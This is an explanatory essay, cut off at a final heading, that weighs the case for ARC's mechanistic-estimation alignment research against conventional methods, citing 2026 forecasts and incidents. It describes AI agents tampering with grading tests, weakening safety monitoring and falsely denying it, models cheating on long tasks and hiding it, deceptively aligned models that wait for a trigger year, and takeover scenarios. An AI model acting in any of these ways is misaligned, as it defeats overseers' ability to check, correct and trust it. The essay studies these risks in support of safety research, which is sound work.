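# The value of theoretical alignment research that seeks mechanistic explanations of neural networks

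## What the theoretical project proposes

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what their developers and users intend. Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, test its behaviour, and change the training when they dislike the results. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, takes a mathematical approach. Its researchers want to calculate what a neural network will do from the numbers inside it, including behaviour that no test has revealed, and use that calculation to make the network safer.

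In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation in 2021 and had just returned to run it, wrote that the AI safety community undervalues this type of work. He thinks ARC's approach is the best single fallback if more conventional methods fail. David Matolcsi, who did theoretical research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that he had become very sceptical of the agenda by the time he left. He sees a decent chance that the research will produce some useful technique along the way, but he doubts that the full plan will work. One reader who replied to Christiano argued that even a complete account of a network's computation would not show whether an action serves someone's purpose, because that depends on people and circumstances outside the network.

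The case for funding or working on such a project depends first on whether it is needed. A fallback has little value if existing methods will keep working on much stronger systems, and there will be no time to build one if they fail too soon. Christiano puts the chance that they break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. The case also depends on whether explanations of the required kind exist, and whether anyone can find them at a price developers would pay. Experiments on small networks, both random and trained, bear directly on this. A successful theory would still have to make AI safer in practice. It would also have to compete for funding with interpretability research, which mostly looks for accounts of networks that people can read, and with alignment audits, which search a trained model for hidden aims or bad behaviour. A funder can estimate the project's value only after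 considering these questions. Christiano estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In a chatbot, the input numbers encode text and the output numbers give a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The calculation runs in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by factors called weights, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The largest models have trillions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand.

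Training starts with random weights and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on a batch of examples. For a chatbot, the loss measures how little probability the network gave to the words that came next. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times on fresh examples. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores whole answers or finished tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

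At both stages, the training signal depends only on what the network does on the training examples. Two networks that behave identically on those examples get the same score, even if they would act very differently on other inputs.

One problem that can arise in that gap is training-gaming, where a model behaves in whatever way training rewards, whether or not the developers intended it. A coding agent that does this might tamper with the tests that grade its code whenever it expects to get away with it. Penalising the tampering that graders catch could produce an agent that stops tampering or one that hides it better, and developers could not tell which from the scores. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that recent public incidents suggest this sort of danger is no longer just theoretical.

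Deceptive alignment means behaving well in training in order to pursue other aims later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A model that games training aims for the high score itself, whereas a deceptively aligned model has another goal and uses the high score to reach deployment with that goal intact. Either one can look the same in test results as a model that does what it should.

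### One neuron, estimated two ways

Researchers usually find out how a network behaves by sampling, which means running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC wants to replace sampling with mechanistic estimates, which are worked out from the network's weights without assuming that it behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, a and b, with weights 3 and 4, so its output is ReLU(3a + 4b). If a and b are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, what is the neuron's average output?

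To estimate the answer by sampling, one might draw 100 pairs of inputs, calculate the output for each pair, and take the average. The outputs have a standard deviation of about 2.92, so the average has a standard error of 2.92/√100, or about 0.29. Two people who tried this could easily get 1.8 and 2.2. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times the computing.

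The average output can be calculated directly from the weights. A sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, and the variances add to 3² + 4² = 25, so 3a + 4b has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The ReLU then sets negative values to zero. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average after that step is σ/√(2π), which here is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. The calculation requires no inputs to be run through the neuron, and it also works for conditions that nobody has sampled. If the standard deviation of b doubled after deployment, the variance of the sum would be 9 + 64 = 73 and the average output would rise to about 3.41, while an estimate based on the old samples would still be near 2.

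Whole networks are much harder. Neurons in the same layer share inputs, so their outputs are correlated, and the ReLU makes those outputs non-normal before the next layer combines them. ARC's estimators therefore have to approximate, and much of the research is about how to do that without performing worse than sampling.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", as Mike Winer, a physicist on its staff, acknowledges in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He instead lists inferences that a mechanistic estimator may not make. It may not conclude that a network's average loss is low because the loss was low on 100 random inputs, or that two neurons are correlated because they moved together in 100 samples. Eric Neyman illustrates how strict this is in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose a function takes strings of n bits, a rough analysis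 of its structure predicts an average output of 0, and it returns 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero for large n, because it counts the 100 checked inputs as 1 and keeps the predicted average of 0 for the rest. To estimate 1, it would need an explanation of why the function always returns 1, and Neyman believes a short one would exist.

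For an ordinary function, this looks like a perverse way to treat good evidence. Winer argues that a trained network is different because gradient descent has heavily optimised its weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

### What clean tests leave open

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 10,000 such tests, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures over a billion uses.

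The bound falls only in proportion to the number of tests. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, an account of two weeks with the group by a visitor with a background in statistical physics, suggests that a system used by billions of people for years might need a guarantee on the order of 10⁻³⁰ per input. By the 3/n rule, that would take 3 × 10³⁰ tests, each requiring a run of the model and a separate check on whether the result was harmful.

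The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Hilton's 2032 model would pass any number of tests that contained no sign of that year, then start to fail when the year arrived. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. But the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* identifies deceptive alignment as a particularly dangerous case where adversarial training might fail.

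Knowing a network's structure could make it possible to estimate very small probabilities. Neyman imagines a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and roughly 3 million samples are enough to estimate it, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. This estimate depends on independence, however, and in a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to cause harm, the conditions might well occur together. Winer makes a related point that when a network is broken into pieces, each piece must be harmless and the pieces must also be unable to combine towards a bad outcome.

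### The plan and its two bets

The procedure ARC hopes for starts during training, when an algorithm monitors gradient descent and detects structure as it forms in the weights. Winer thinks this monitoring is necessary because a trained network could be too scrambled to analyse. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible inspection of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do.

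The algorithm converts what it finds into advice, which is extra information about the network's structure that an estimator can use instead of finding that structure itself. The estimator uses the weights, the advice and a description of the inputs the model will receive to estimate a quantity that matters for safety, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers then train the model to reduce that estimate until it is acceptably small.

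The method would depart from current practice by training against the estimate. An ordinary loss depends on behaviour on the training examples, while a loss built on a mechanistic estimate could depend on what the model would do in situations that never came up. In principle, it could penalise the 2032 model years ahead of time. Someone would still have to specify what counts as a catastrophe. Neyman suggests using a system of existing AI models that investigates each output at length and classifies it, though he acknowledges that a smarter model could learn to fool such a detector.

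The parts of this plan are at very different stages. ARC has estimators that compete with sampling on some networks with random weights, where there is no learned structure to describe. Winer writes that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in identifying learned structure and turning it into advice. It has also spent very little time on real-world data, or on deciding what a model should be aligned to.

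Christiano says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and the second is that it is feasible to find good explanations for the behaviour of neural networks. He considers the first very likely. He argues that in mathematics and physics, people have in essentially every case come to understand surprising results well enough to predict them. They have not done this in machine learning. For example, they can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves randomly generated maths problems, but they cannot derive that rate by analysing how the model works.

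Neyman gives less than even odds of finding the explanations. ARC hopes that gradient descent, which found the network, can also find the explanation, using about as much computing as the training did. Neyman considers doubling the computing a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, though a company racing its competitors may disagree. ARC's more exact target is the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that some mechanistic estimate, given suitable advice, is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing.

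The explanations need not be readable by people. Neyman expects them to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to process, and they may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. When a reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like, Christiano replied that it would never produce the statement that the program is not trying to win, but the estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where it was not trying. Similarly, an AI's attempt to seize control would appear as a sharp rise in the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. Without the need for readability, explanations can grow with the networks, but nobody can check them by reading them, so trust has to come from proofs about the estimator and from how accurate its estimates turn out to be.

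### History and people

ARC reached this plan in stages. Its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge addressed how to get a model to report what it knows when its outputs do not show it. For instance, if a burglar tampers with a security camera, a model that predicts the footage may forecast a normal picture even though it has internally registered the tampering. The 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* sought to formalize heuristic mathematical reasoning, which gives grounds to expect a fact without proving it. Filan (2023), interviewing co-author Mark Xu, explained that the hope was to define mathematically when something strange is happening inside a network. In 2025 ARC turned to competing with sampling, which gave it a benchmark that experiments or proofs can check. Neyman, who first came to ARC as an intern in 2022, wrote that its progress in 2025 was the fastest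 he had seen.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using human judgements of its answers as the reward. He has since worked on AI safety for the US government, and he joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 while continuing to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Jacob Hilton is ARC's vice-president of research. ARC lists three other full-time researchers, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer, and no longer lists Neyman and Xu. Christiano expects the group to grow rapidly.

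## Is another approach needed, and is now the time?

Christiano's case for ARC starts with his guess, in *Returning to ARC*, that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He values research on these methods and thinks many people should keep doing it, but he worries that the methods could all fail at about the same time, when it would be too late to start on a replacement.

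One reader found the estimate confusing, since current models already fail to do what people intend. Christiano replied that methods "break down" when developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. A coding agent that tampers with its tests is misaligned, but by this definition the methods used on it have not broken down, because it does useful work and cannot seize control. He thinks a few lines of defence remain before existing systems pose a significant risk of takeover, but he does not know how long they will last. His definition makes the forecast hard to test in advance, because bad behaviour in today's products is only indirect evidence about whether the same methods will work on much stronger models.

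### What most alignment researchers work on

Christiano sorts the large majority of current alignment research into three groups. One tries to understand and shape how models generalise, or apply what they learned in training to new situations. Researchers in this group might change the mix of training tasks, or add documents that describe how a well-behaved model acts, and then test which version behaves better on unfamiliar tasks. They look for changes that do not make the model less capable, because a company in a race is unlikely to accept changes that do.

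Another group tries to prevent harmful behaviour even if a model is inclined towards it. They build monitors for an agent's actions, and they limit what the agent can do so that an attempt to take over would fail. They also look for training methods that give a model no incentive to try. A third group tries to detect misalignment, using better tests and tools for examining a model's internals. Its findings could lead a company to delay a release or give a regulator grounds to act.

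These groups cover everyday practice at AI companies as well as published research. Christiano includes adjustments to reinforcement learning environments, extra training on documents about the intended behaviour, and language models that monitor live traffic. He says the largest exception is ambitious interpretability, which aims to explain fully how a network works in terms humans can understand. He considers it close to ARC's own plan.

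### Why the methods might fail together

Research on generalisation can succeed only if some affordable change to training makes a model less likely to game it. Christiano thinks it is possible that very capable models will end up gaming their training however developers set it up. If so, neither a better curriculum nor a better set of documents would help, and every project of this type would fail for the same reason.

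Preventing a harmful action depends on someone recognising it. As models get stronger, they will propose things that people cannot evaluate unaided, such as large changes to a company's software, and developers will ask other AI systems for advice. If developers cannot trust those systems either, they may be unable to tell a real warning from a false alarm, even when they have the evidence. Christiano says that optimists about these methods usually expect them to stop working at some such point. Nobody knows when that will happen, but he thinks it would affect many methods at once.

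Developers can detect misalignment and still have no way to fix it. Penalising the behaviour they caught might only teach the model to hide it, and a powerful enough model might avoid the penalty by stopping people from discovering the problem or regaining control. Current systems already recognise evaluations, so a deceptively aligned model might even look better in tests than one that merely chases reward. Training would then reinforce the change that gave the model its hidden aims.

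How closely these failures are linked greatly affects the estimate. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Suppose that three approaches each have a one-half chance of failing and that any one of them would be enough. The chance that all three fail is then 12.5% if they fail independently and 50% if they always fail together. Christiano's 20–30% falls between the two. But this calculation counts detection as one of the three, and detection cannot fix a model by itself. With only the other two approaches, independent failures would already give 25%, so his estimate does not require the failures to be strongly linked, and mostly requires each approach to be about as unreliable as he thinks.

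ARC's plan could still fail, but it should fail for different reasons. Another reader thought the plan belonged with research on generalisation, and Christiano partly agreed. He replied that most researchers in that area keep the ordinary loss and adjust other parts of the process in the hope of good behaviour elsewhere, whereas ARC wants to change the loss itself. He thinks this would probably work even if competitive reinforcement learning always produced training-gaming. The two approaches overlap somewhat because ARC would need a learned description of the real world that also generalises well.

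### The evidence from 2026

The most encouraging result for existing methods came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test made of fictional dilemmas. The models also improved when trained on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

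Research on generalisation depends on effects like these, where what a model learns in one kind of situation changes its behaviour in a very different one. They are evidence against the idea that nothing developers adjust will matter. But the researchers measured behaviour in models that people can still supervise, so the results cannot rule out that a stronger model would behave well because it expects a test. The effect may also be atypical, since Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly.

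Agents in real use have given more cause for concern. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. ABC News then reported that in two cases OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one agent had falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be benign over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Methods for preventing harm depend on monitoring, so an agent that weakens it is a problem whatever its motives.

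Christiano writes that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government. The same behaviour would only have to appear in smarter models. He may be right, but such incidents do not establish this. An agent that oversteps to finish a task would not necessarily plan against its operators over months, and developers can respond to each failure they notice.

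Some of the evidence is available only inside the companies. Axios reported in November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their strongest internal models are safe to release. It also reported that these models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some of the employees think the problem is fixable, while others say training should stop. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether current methods are reaching a limit or the companies are using them badly.

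Researchers also disagree about how well aligned the public models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) wrote that he considered most current language models pretty well aligned, and that he would probably trust the values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human. He was still very worried about later models. He wrote that alignment would be about as hard as building a steam engine if developers only had to train away problems that they can easily detect in a model's behaviour, but he thought that the reasons to expect something harder had not yet come into play. On that view, the good behaviour of models in 2025 and the incidents of 2026 are weak evidence about whether existing methods will last, because both concern problems that people can see.

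### Good methods, badly used

One reader of Christiano's announcement thought he was far too generous to current techniques, and that no alignment method now in use has a chance of scaling much further. The reader said that most of what companies call alignment consists of building reinforcement learning environments vaguely connected to good behaviour. The reader added that the recent cybersecurity incidents occurred at roughly similar rates in all companies' models, even though the companies differ substantially in how they approach alignment and how much they invest in it. Companies also supervised frontier models so little that they took weeks to notice the models were hacking outside firms.

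Christiano replied that he does count adjusting the environments as a technique, and that he thinks such changes are more likely to help than the reader does. They did not resolve the disagreement. The reader accepted that such adjustments could conceivably scale, especially if developers went much more slowly, but thought the case for this was very weak.

If the reader is right, a backup is more likely to be necessary than Christiano supposes, and the case for ARC is stronger. But the details of the incidents also suggest that a company that leaves its agents unsupervised may need engineers and stricter rules more urgently than a new theory of neural networks, since it has not yet learned whether supervision works.

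Christiano thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle scale to broadly superhuman AI, but that an AI takeover happens anyway because developers implement them poorly. Current systems do not use these methods to their limits, and he believes pushing them much harder could significantly reduce the risk. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

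His probabilities can be used to estimate how much this objection matters. He thinks an AI takeover is about as likely overall as a breakdown of existing methods, though he says the similarity is partly a coincidence. Suppose both probabilities are 25%, and half of the breakdowns lead to takeover, while in the other half people find a new method or agree not to build uncontrollable AI. Breakdowns then account for 12.5 percentage points of the takeover risk, and the other 12.5 come from cases where the available methods were good enough. If people avoid takeover in only a fifth of the breakdowns, breakdowns account for 20 of the 25 points. A funder's choice between ARC and better implementation therefore depends partly on how likely people are to avoid takeover after existing methods fail.

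ARC's methods would also face the implementation problem, because a mechanistic estimate would help only if a developer used it and acted on the result. A company that will not pay for careful monitoring may not double its computing for ARC's explanations either.

When another reader asked about the risk in worlds where existing methods can scale, Christiano said he did not mean that those worlds were easy. He thinks technical people should by default work on reducing the chance of failure in them. So he is arguing for some people to work on a backup while most do not. The objection has less force against a small group of mathematicians working on theory than it would against moving the field's resources there. It would have more force against an ARC researcher who could do excellent work on monitoring at an AI company.

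In a public lecture in Toronto in November, Christiano said that the danger was plausible enough to require preparation whether its probability was 5%, 50% or 90%. Henry (2026) agrees in *Whatever the Odds* but adds that the odds should determine how much people spend. Henry was writing about reading a model's internals in general, which has uses at any level of risk. The odds matter more for a backup plan, because if existing methods are nearly certain to work, the same money would do more good helping companies apply them.

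### What the extra time would be for

In Christiano's bad scenario, existing methods can no longer produce an AI system that is both competitive and safe. Good monitoring or an agreement to slow down might delay disaster, but he describes such work as buying time for another approach.

He expects it to gain months or years rather than decades. He writes that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very challenging even after dramatic evidence of danger, and he thinks such a delay is less likely than not. One reason, he told Patel, is that security at the leading AI companies is so weak that if a company held back a dangerous model, thieves might steal the model or the techniques for building it. He wants the companies to pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect both.

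Christiano imagines those months as chaotic, with people too busy with immediate threats to attend to anything else, and AI speeding up much of the work without yet replacing human labour. He doubts that people would start and finish an ambitious research programme in those conditions. He also doubts that watching the existing methods fail would suggest how to replace them, since researchers can already describe the likely failure.

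Christiano made a similar argument for early work in a 2016 post, reprinted in *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026). He proposed that people might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. They would not know how to align it, he wrote, and building it would not necessarily teach them. He rejected the reply that researchers would know how to solve the problem when it arose. He now considers the post a good description of AI in 2026, and expects the remaining changes before broadly superhuman AI to be smaller than those of the past ten years.

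That record is good evidence that people can think usefully about a future system before it exists. It is less clear whether their solutions will be useful. Morgan S credits the post with helping to establish the approach that most alignment researchers now take, so early thinking did influence the field, but it led towards the methods that Christiano now fears may break down. Christiano also says that in 2016 he focused too much on inventing new methods and underrated scientific understanding, which he now thinks should be the large majority of alignment work.

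Theory may at least stay useful for longer than fixes to particular models. A technique that made GPT-3 follow instructions better probably helped its immediate successor too, but several generations later it would make almost no difference, because developers would have found an equivalent on their own. An estimator that worked for networks of any size would not go out of date this way as long as people kept training networks by gradient descent.

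### Leaving the theory to AI

Even someone who accepts that the world needs a backup might prefer to let AI develop it. If AI systems will soon be better researchers than people, they might later do a year's worth of today's human work in a few days. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, reports from the Patel interview that the closest thing OpenAI and Anthropic have to a plan is the hope that more capable AI will solve alignment for them. Christiano thinks things will probably end badly unless the AI comes up with something clever that people have missed. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating, to help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI finds the solution during the rapid progress.

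AI's mathematical results in 2026 make this hope more reasonable than it was a year earlier. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Much of ARC's work is also mathematics that can be checked by proof or experiment, so AI might be able to take over more of it than of most conceptual alignment work.

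AI can already do some alignment research when the results can be scored. In an August 2026 study, Anthropic gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix, including sycophancy, in which a model abandons the truth to agree with a user. Each agent had benchmarks for one failure, a scoring method, a target model to train and a fixed evaluation procedure. On deception, the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in an audit that used longer conversations.

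The target models were small, and the scores measured behaviour. Agents like these could make research on generalisation much faster, which would reduce the need for ARC if that research can succeed. They would help much less if strong models had learned to game training, because better concealment could then raise the benchmark scores.

Models have done worse on harder tasks without a clear score. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that often seem to make sloppy or incomplete work look good, mostly on large tasks that are difficult to check automatically. On very difficult tasks in long runs, the models quite commonly cheat without making this clear. Another AI that continues the project often fails to report the cheating too, perhaps partly because the write-up has convinced it.

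This is a problem for a popular optimistic plan in which each aligned model helps people monitor and align a slightly smarter one. The plan needs the first model to be trustworthy and every later model to judge its successor correctly. It fails if a reviewing model accepts a misleading write-up, even if that model has no bad intentions.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* that much conceptual research is harder to evaluate, and so harder to automate safely, than empirical research. Experiments can test empirical results, but people have to judge much conceptual work by thinking through the arguments. Christiano expects the same difficulty. He writes that AI's conceptual work may remain "slop", polished for short-term approval, and that people may struggle to understand an AI's solution in an unfamiliar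 field quickly enough to trust it. Using large numbers of AI researchers would not remove the problem, because some research has to happen in sequence and a thousand copies cannot always do a year's work in a few hours.

A program can check only part of the research on ARC's agenda. It can compare an estimator's error with that of sampling, but it can't yet decide whether the estimator is mechanistic, because ARC has no formal definition of the term. An AI optimizing for a high score could therefore disguise sampling as a mechanistic estimate.

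A comment under Christiano's announcement shows how this could take up researchers' time. Christiano had written that explaining the AlgZoo models, a collection of tiny trained networks from ARC, would be a huge milestone. A reader who had been working on ARC's recent contest replied that their software had already done it, and attached a summary written by Fable, one of Anthropic's models. According to the summary, the accuracy of a network with 432 parameters, calculated from the weights, was 0.953019, which matched the sampled accuracy exactly.

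The exact match is a reason for caution. An accuracy estimated from a million random inputs would have a standard error of about 0.0002, so an independent calculation would normally differ from it at or before the fourth decimal place. The sample may have been much larger, or both figures may have come from the same inputs, in which case the software measured the network's accuracy without explaining it. The author offered to share the private code with ARC, but its researchers would have to study the code to find out. With capable AI, they might receive hundreds of equally confident reports.

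People can make this easier by preparing the problem before they hand it over to AI. They can write precise definitions, build tests that expose disguised sampling, and collect small examples where the right answer is known. Christiano argues that in a crisis AI will be least helpful with ambitious projects that nobody has already systematised. The Alignment Research Center's own problem is still changing. In his 2026 account for the group, Winer notes that two earlier public descriptions of the agenda leave out much of what the group now considers central. The changing agenda is a reason to do more preparation now, but it also means that some of today's definitions may be of no use to the AI systems that take over the project.

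ARC already uses AI extensively in its research and is hiring an automation lead to build better tools, secure access to models and computing, and automate the group's work as quickly as possible. The case for waiting is strongest for routine derivations and experiments, because AI may soon make them very cheap. It is much weaker for choosing research questions, since people will need those before they can use the cheap labour.

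### If superintelligence is a year away

Christiano's forecasts became more urgent during the autumn of 2026. In September, he estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within a year, and 15% within three years. He thought the full automation of AI research could be several months to several years away. He wrote that in the six months after that, algorithms could improve by more than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He believed this would produce superintelligence.

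In November, Christiano told Patel there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. These are rough personal judgements, and Christiano said he had no precise model behind the September figures.

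Other forecasters disagree about the dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. *Lines of Defense for Transformative AI* (Fae Initiative, 2026) cites research in which frontier agents still struggled with open-ended AI research, but adds that outsiders cannot easily tell who is right without more information from the companies.

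A one-year horizon would be very hard for ARC, because it has no working method for large trained networks and new researchers take time to become useful. ARC's procedure is also supposed to run while a network trains, so a developer would need it before training the dangerous model. If the procedure were discovered even a month too late, the developer might have to retrain its most valuable system. In that third of cases, ARC's most likely contribution is a well-prepared problem that AI systems can work on during whatever delay people manage to arrange.

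The same horizon makes a late start less realistic. If existing methods fail next year, nobody will have time to recruit a team, choose a research direction and find out which early ideas don't work. Christiano also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance the group will find out within 6–12 months. A funder could therefore get important evidence about the approach before committing to several years of support. In the two-thirds of cases without superintelligence by then, the researchers could use what they had learned.

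If Erdil is right about 2040, the longer horizon would give ARC far more time to find explanations, but it would also give developers more time to improve existing methods and let other researchers start on the theory later with better tools. Early theoretical work is most valuable if superintelligence is several years away, because there would be time to make progress, but not enough to wait for current methods to fail before starting. Any slowdown that extended the time available from one year to three would make ARC's work more useful, so its supporters have a reason to want better security at the AI companies and an agreement to pause.

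## Does every behaviour have an explanation?

The first bet of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), that all computational phenomena have good explanations, goes back to a principle from pure mathematics. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman credits it to Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who asked why mathematicians feel sure of statements that nobody has proved. For example, most mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. Nobody knows of a reason why one digit should appear more often than the others, and without one, a lasting excess of 3s would be an outrageous coincidence. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

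The reason does not have to be a proof. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, the principle would require only an argument that made the excess unsurprising. Neyman gives the real example of Chebyshev's bias, in which primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but their proof depends on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

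ARC applies the same reasoning to networks. A trained network is a mathematical object with a very surprising property, a loss far lower than that of a network with random weights. ARC infers that something in the weights accounts for the difference. In ARC's version of the principle, the explanation also should not be much longer than the fact it explains.

### Reasons without proofs

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A short calculation makes it very plausible. Near a large number x, about one number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in every (ln x)² numbers. Summing this rate over all numbers below a million predicts about 6,250 pairs, and the predicted total grows without limit as the range gets longer.

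The true count of twin prime pairs below a million is 8,169. The estimate is too low because n being prime affects the chance that n + 2 is prime. Every prime above 2 is odd, so n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance, because when n is a prime above 3, n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time, compared with a third of the time for an arbitrary number. Similar corrections for all the other primes bring the overall factor to about 1.32 and the prediction to 8,248, within 1% of the true count.

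Heuristic explanations generally treat quantities as independent until someone points out a link, and are then revised to account for it. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic explanation may always need another revision, because it doesn't rule out further links that nobody has noticed. For example, an unnoticed link could mean that there are only finitely many twin primes, with the largest pair beyond the reach of computers.

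Proofs have been much harder to get. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs lie within 70 million of each other, and other mathematicians soon cut this to 246. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 brought it down to 186, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！*.

### A function that behaves like a coin

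Writing for the Alignment Research Center, Winer uses another example from number theory to show how to treat evidence in a mechanistic estimate. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

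Suppose someone checks 100 of these numbers at random and finds that λ is +1 for 60 of them and −1 for 40, for a total of 20. Sampling would put the average at 20/100, or 0.2. A mechanistic estimate might instead presume that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated, which gives an estimate of zero before any checking. The 100 checked values then change that estimate only by their contribution to the true average, 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. In general, sampling divides the total of the checked values by the number checked, while the mechanistic estimate divides it by 2³⁰.

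If λ does behave like a series of fair coin flips, its average over 2³⁰ numbers should be around 1/√(2³⁰) in size, or 0.00003, and the mechanistic estimate would be wrong by about that much. Sampling with 100 checks would typically be wrong by 0.1, and would need about a billion checks to be as accurate. But if the presumptions are false, the mechanistic estimate could be far off, and the 100 checks would do almost nothing to correct it.

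Strictly speaking, the values of λ are not independent, because multiplying a number by 4 adds two prime factors and leaves λ unchanged. For example, 991332184 is 4 × 247833046, so the two numbers have the same λ, although Winer writes that learning λ(991332184) should not change a guess about any other value. An estimator could take the rule λ(4n) = λ(n) as advice.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The hypothesis implies that the total of λ up to N stays below N^(1/2 + ε) for any positive ε once N is large enough, so +1s and −1s cancel almost as well as coin flips would. This is the predicted cancellation, but it does not establish that the values are independent, or even that λ(i) and λ(i + 1) are uncorrelated.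 Winer therefore overstates the hypothesis in writing that independence would follow from it.

The proof also shows how much longer a proof can be than an explanation. It is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge, who worked with Claude, tried to produce a version for human readers and gave up after more than 250,000 pages. The heuristic reason to expect the result is simply that the values of λ look like coin flips. ARC can accept an explanation that nobody can read, but not one that is millions of times longer than the fact it explains.

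### The computational conjecture

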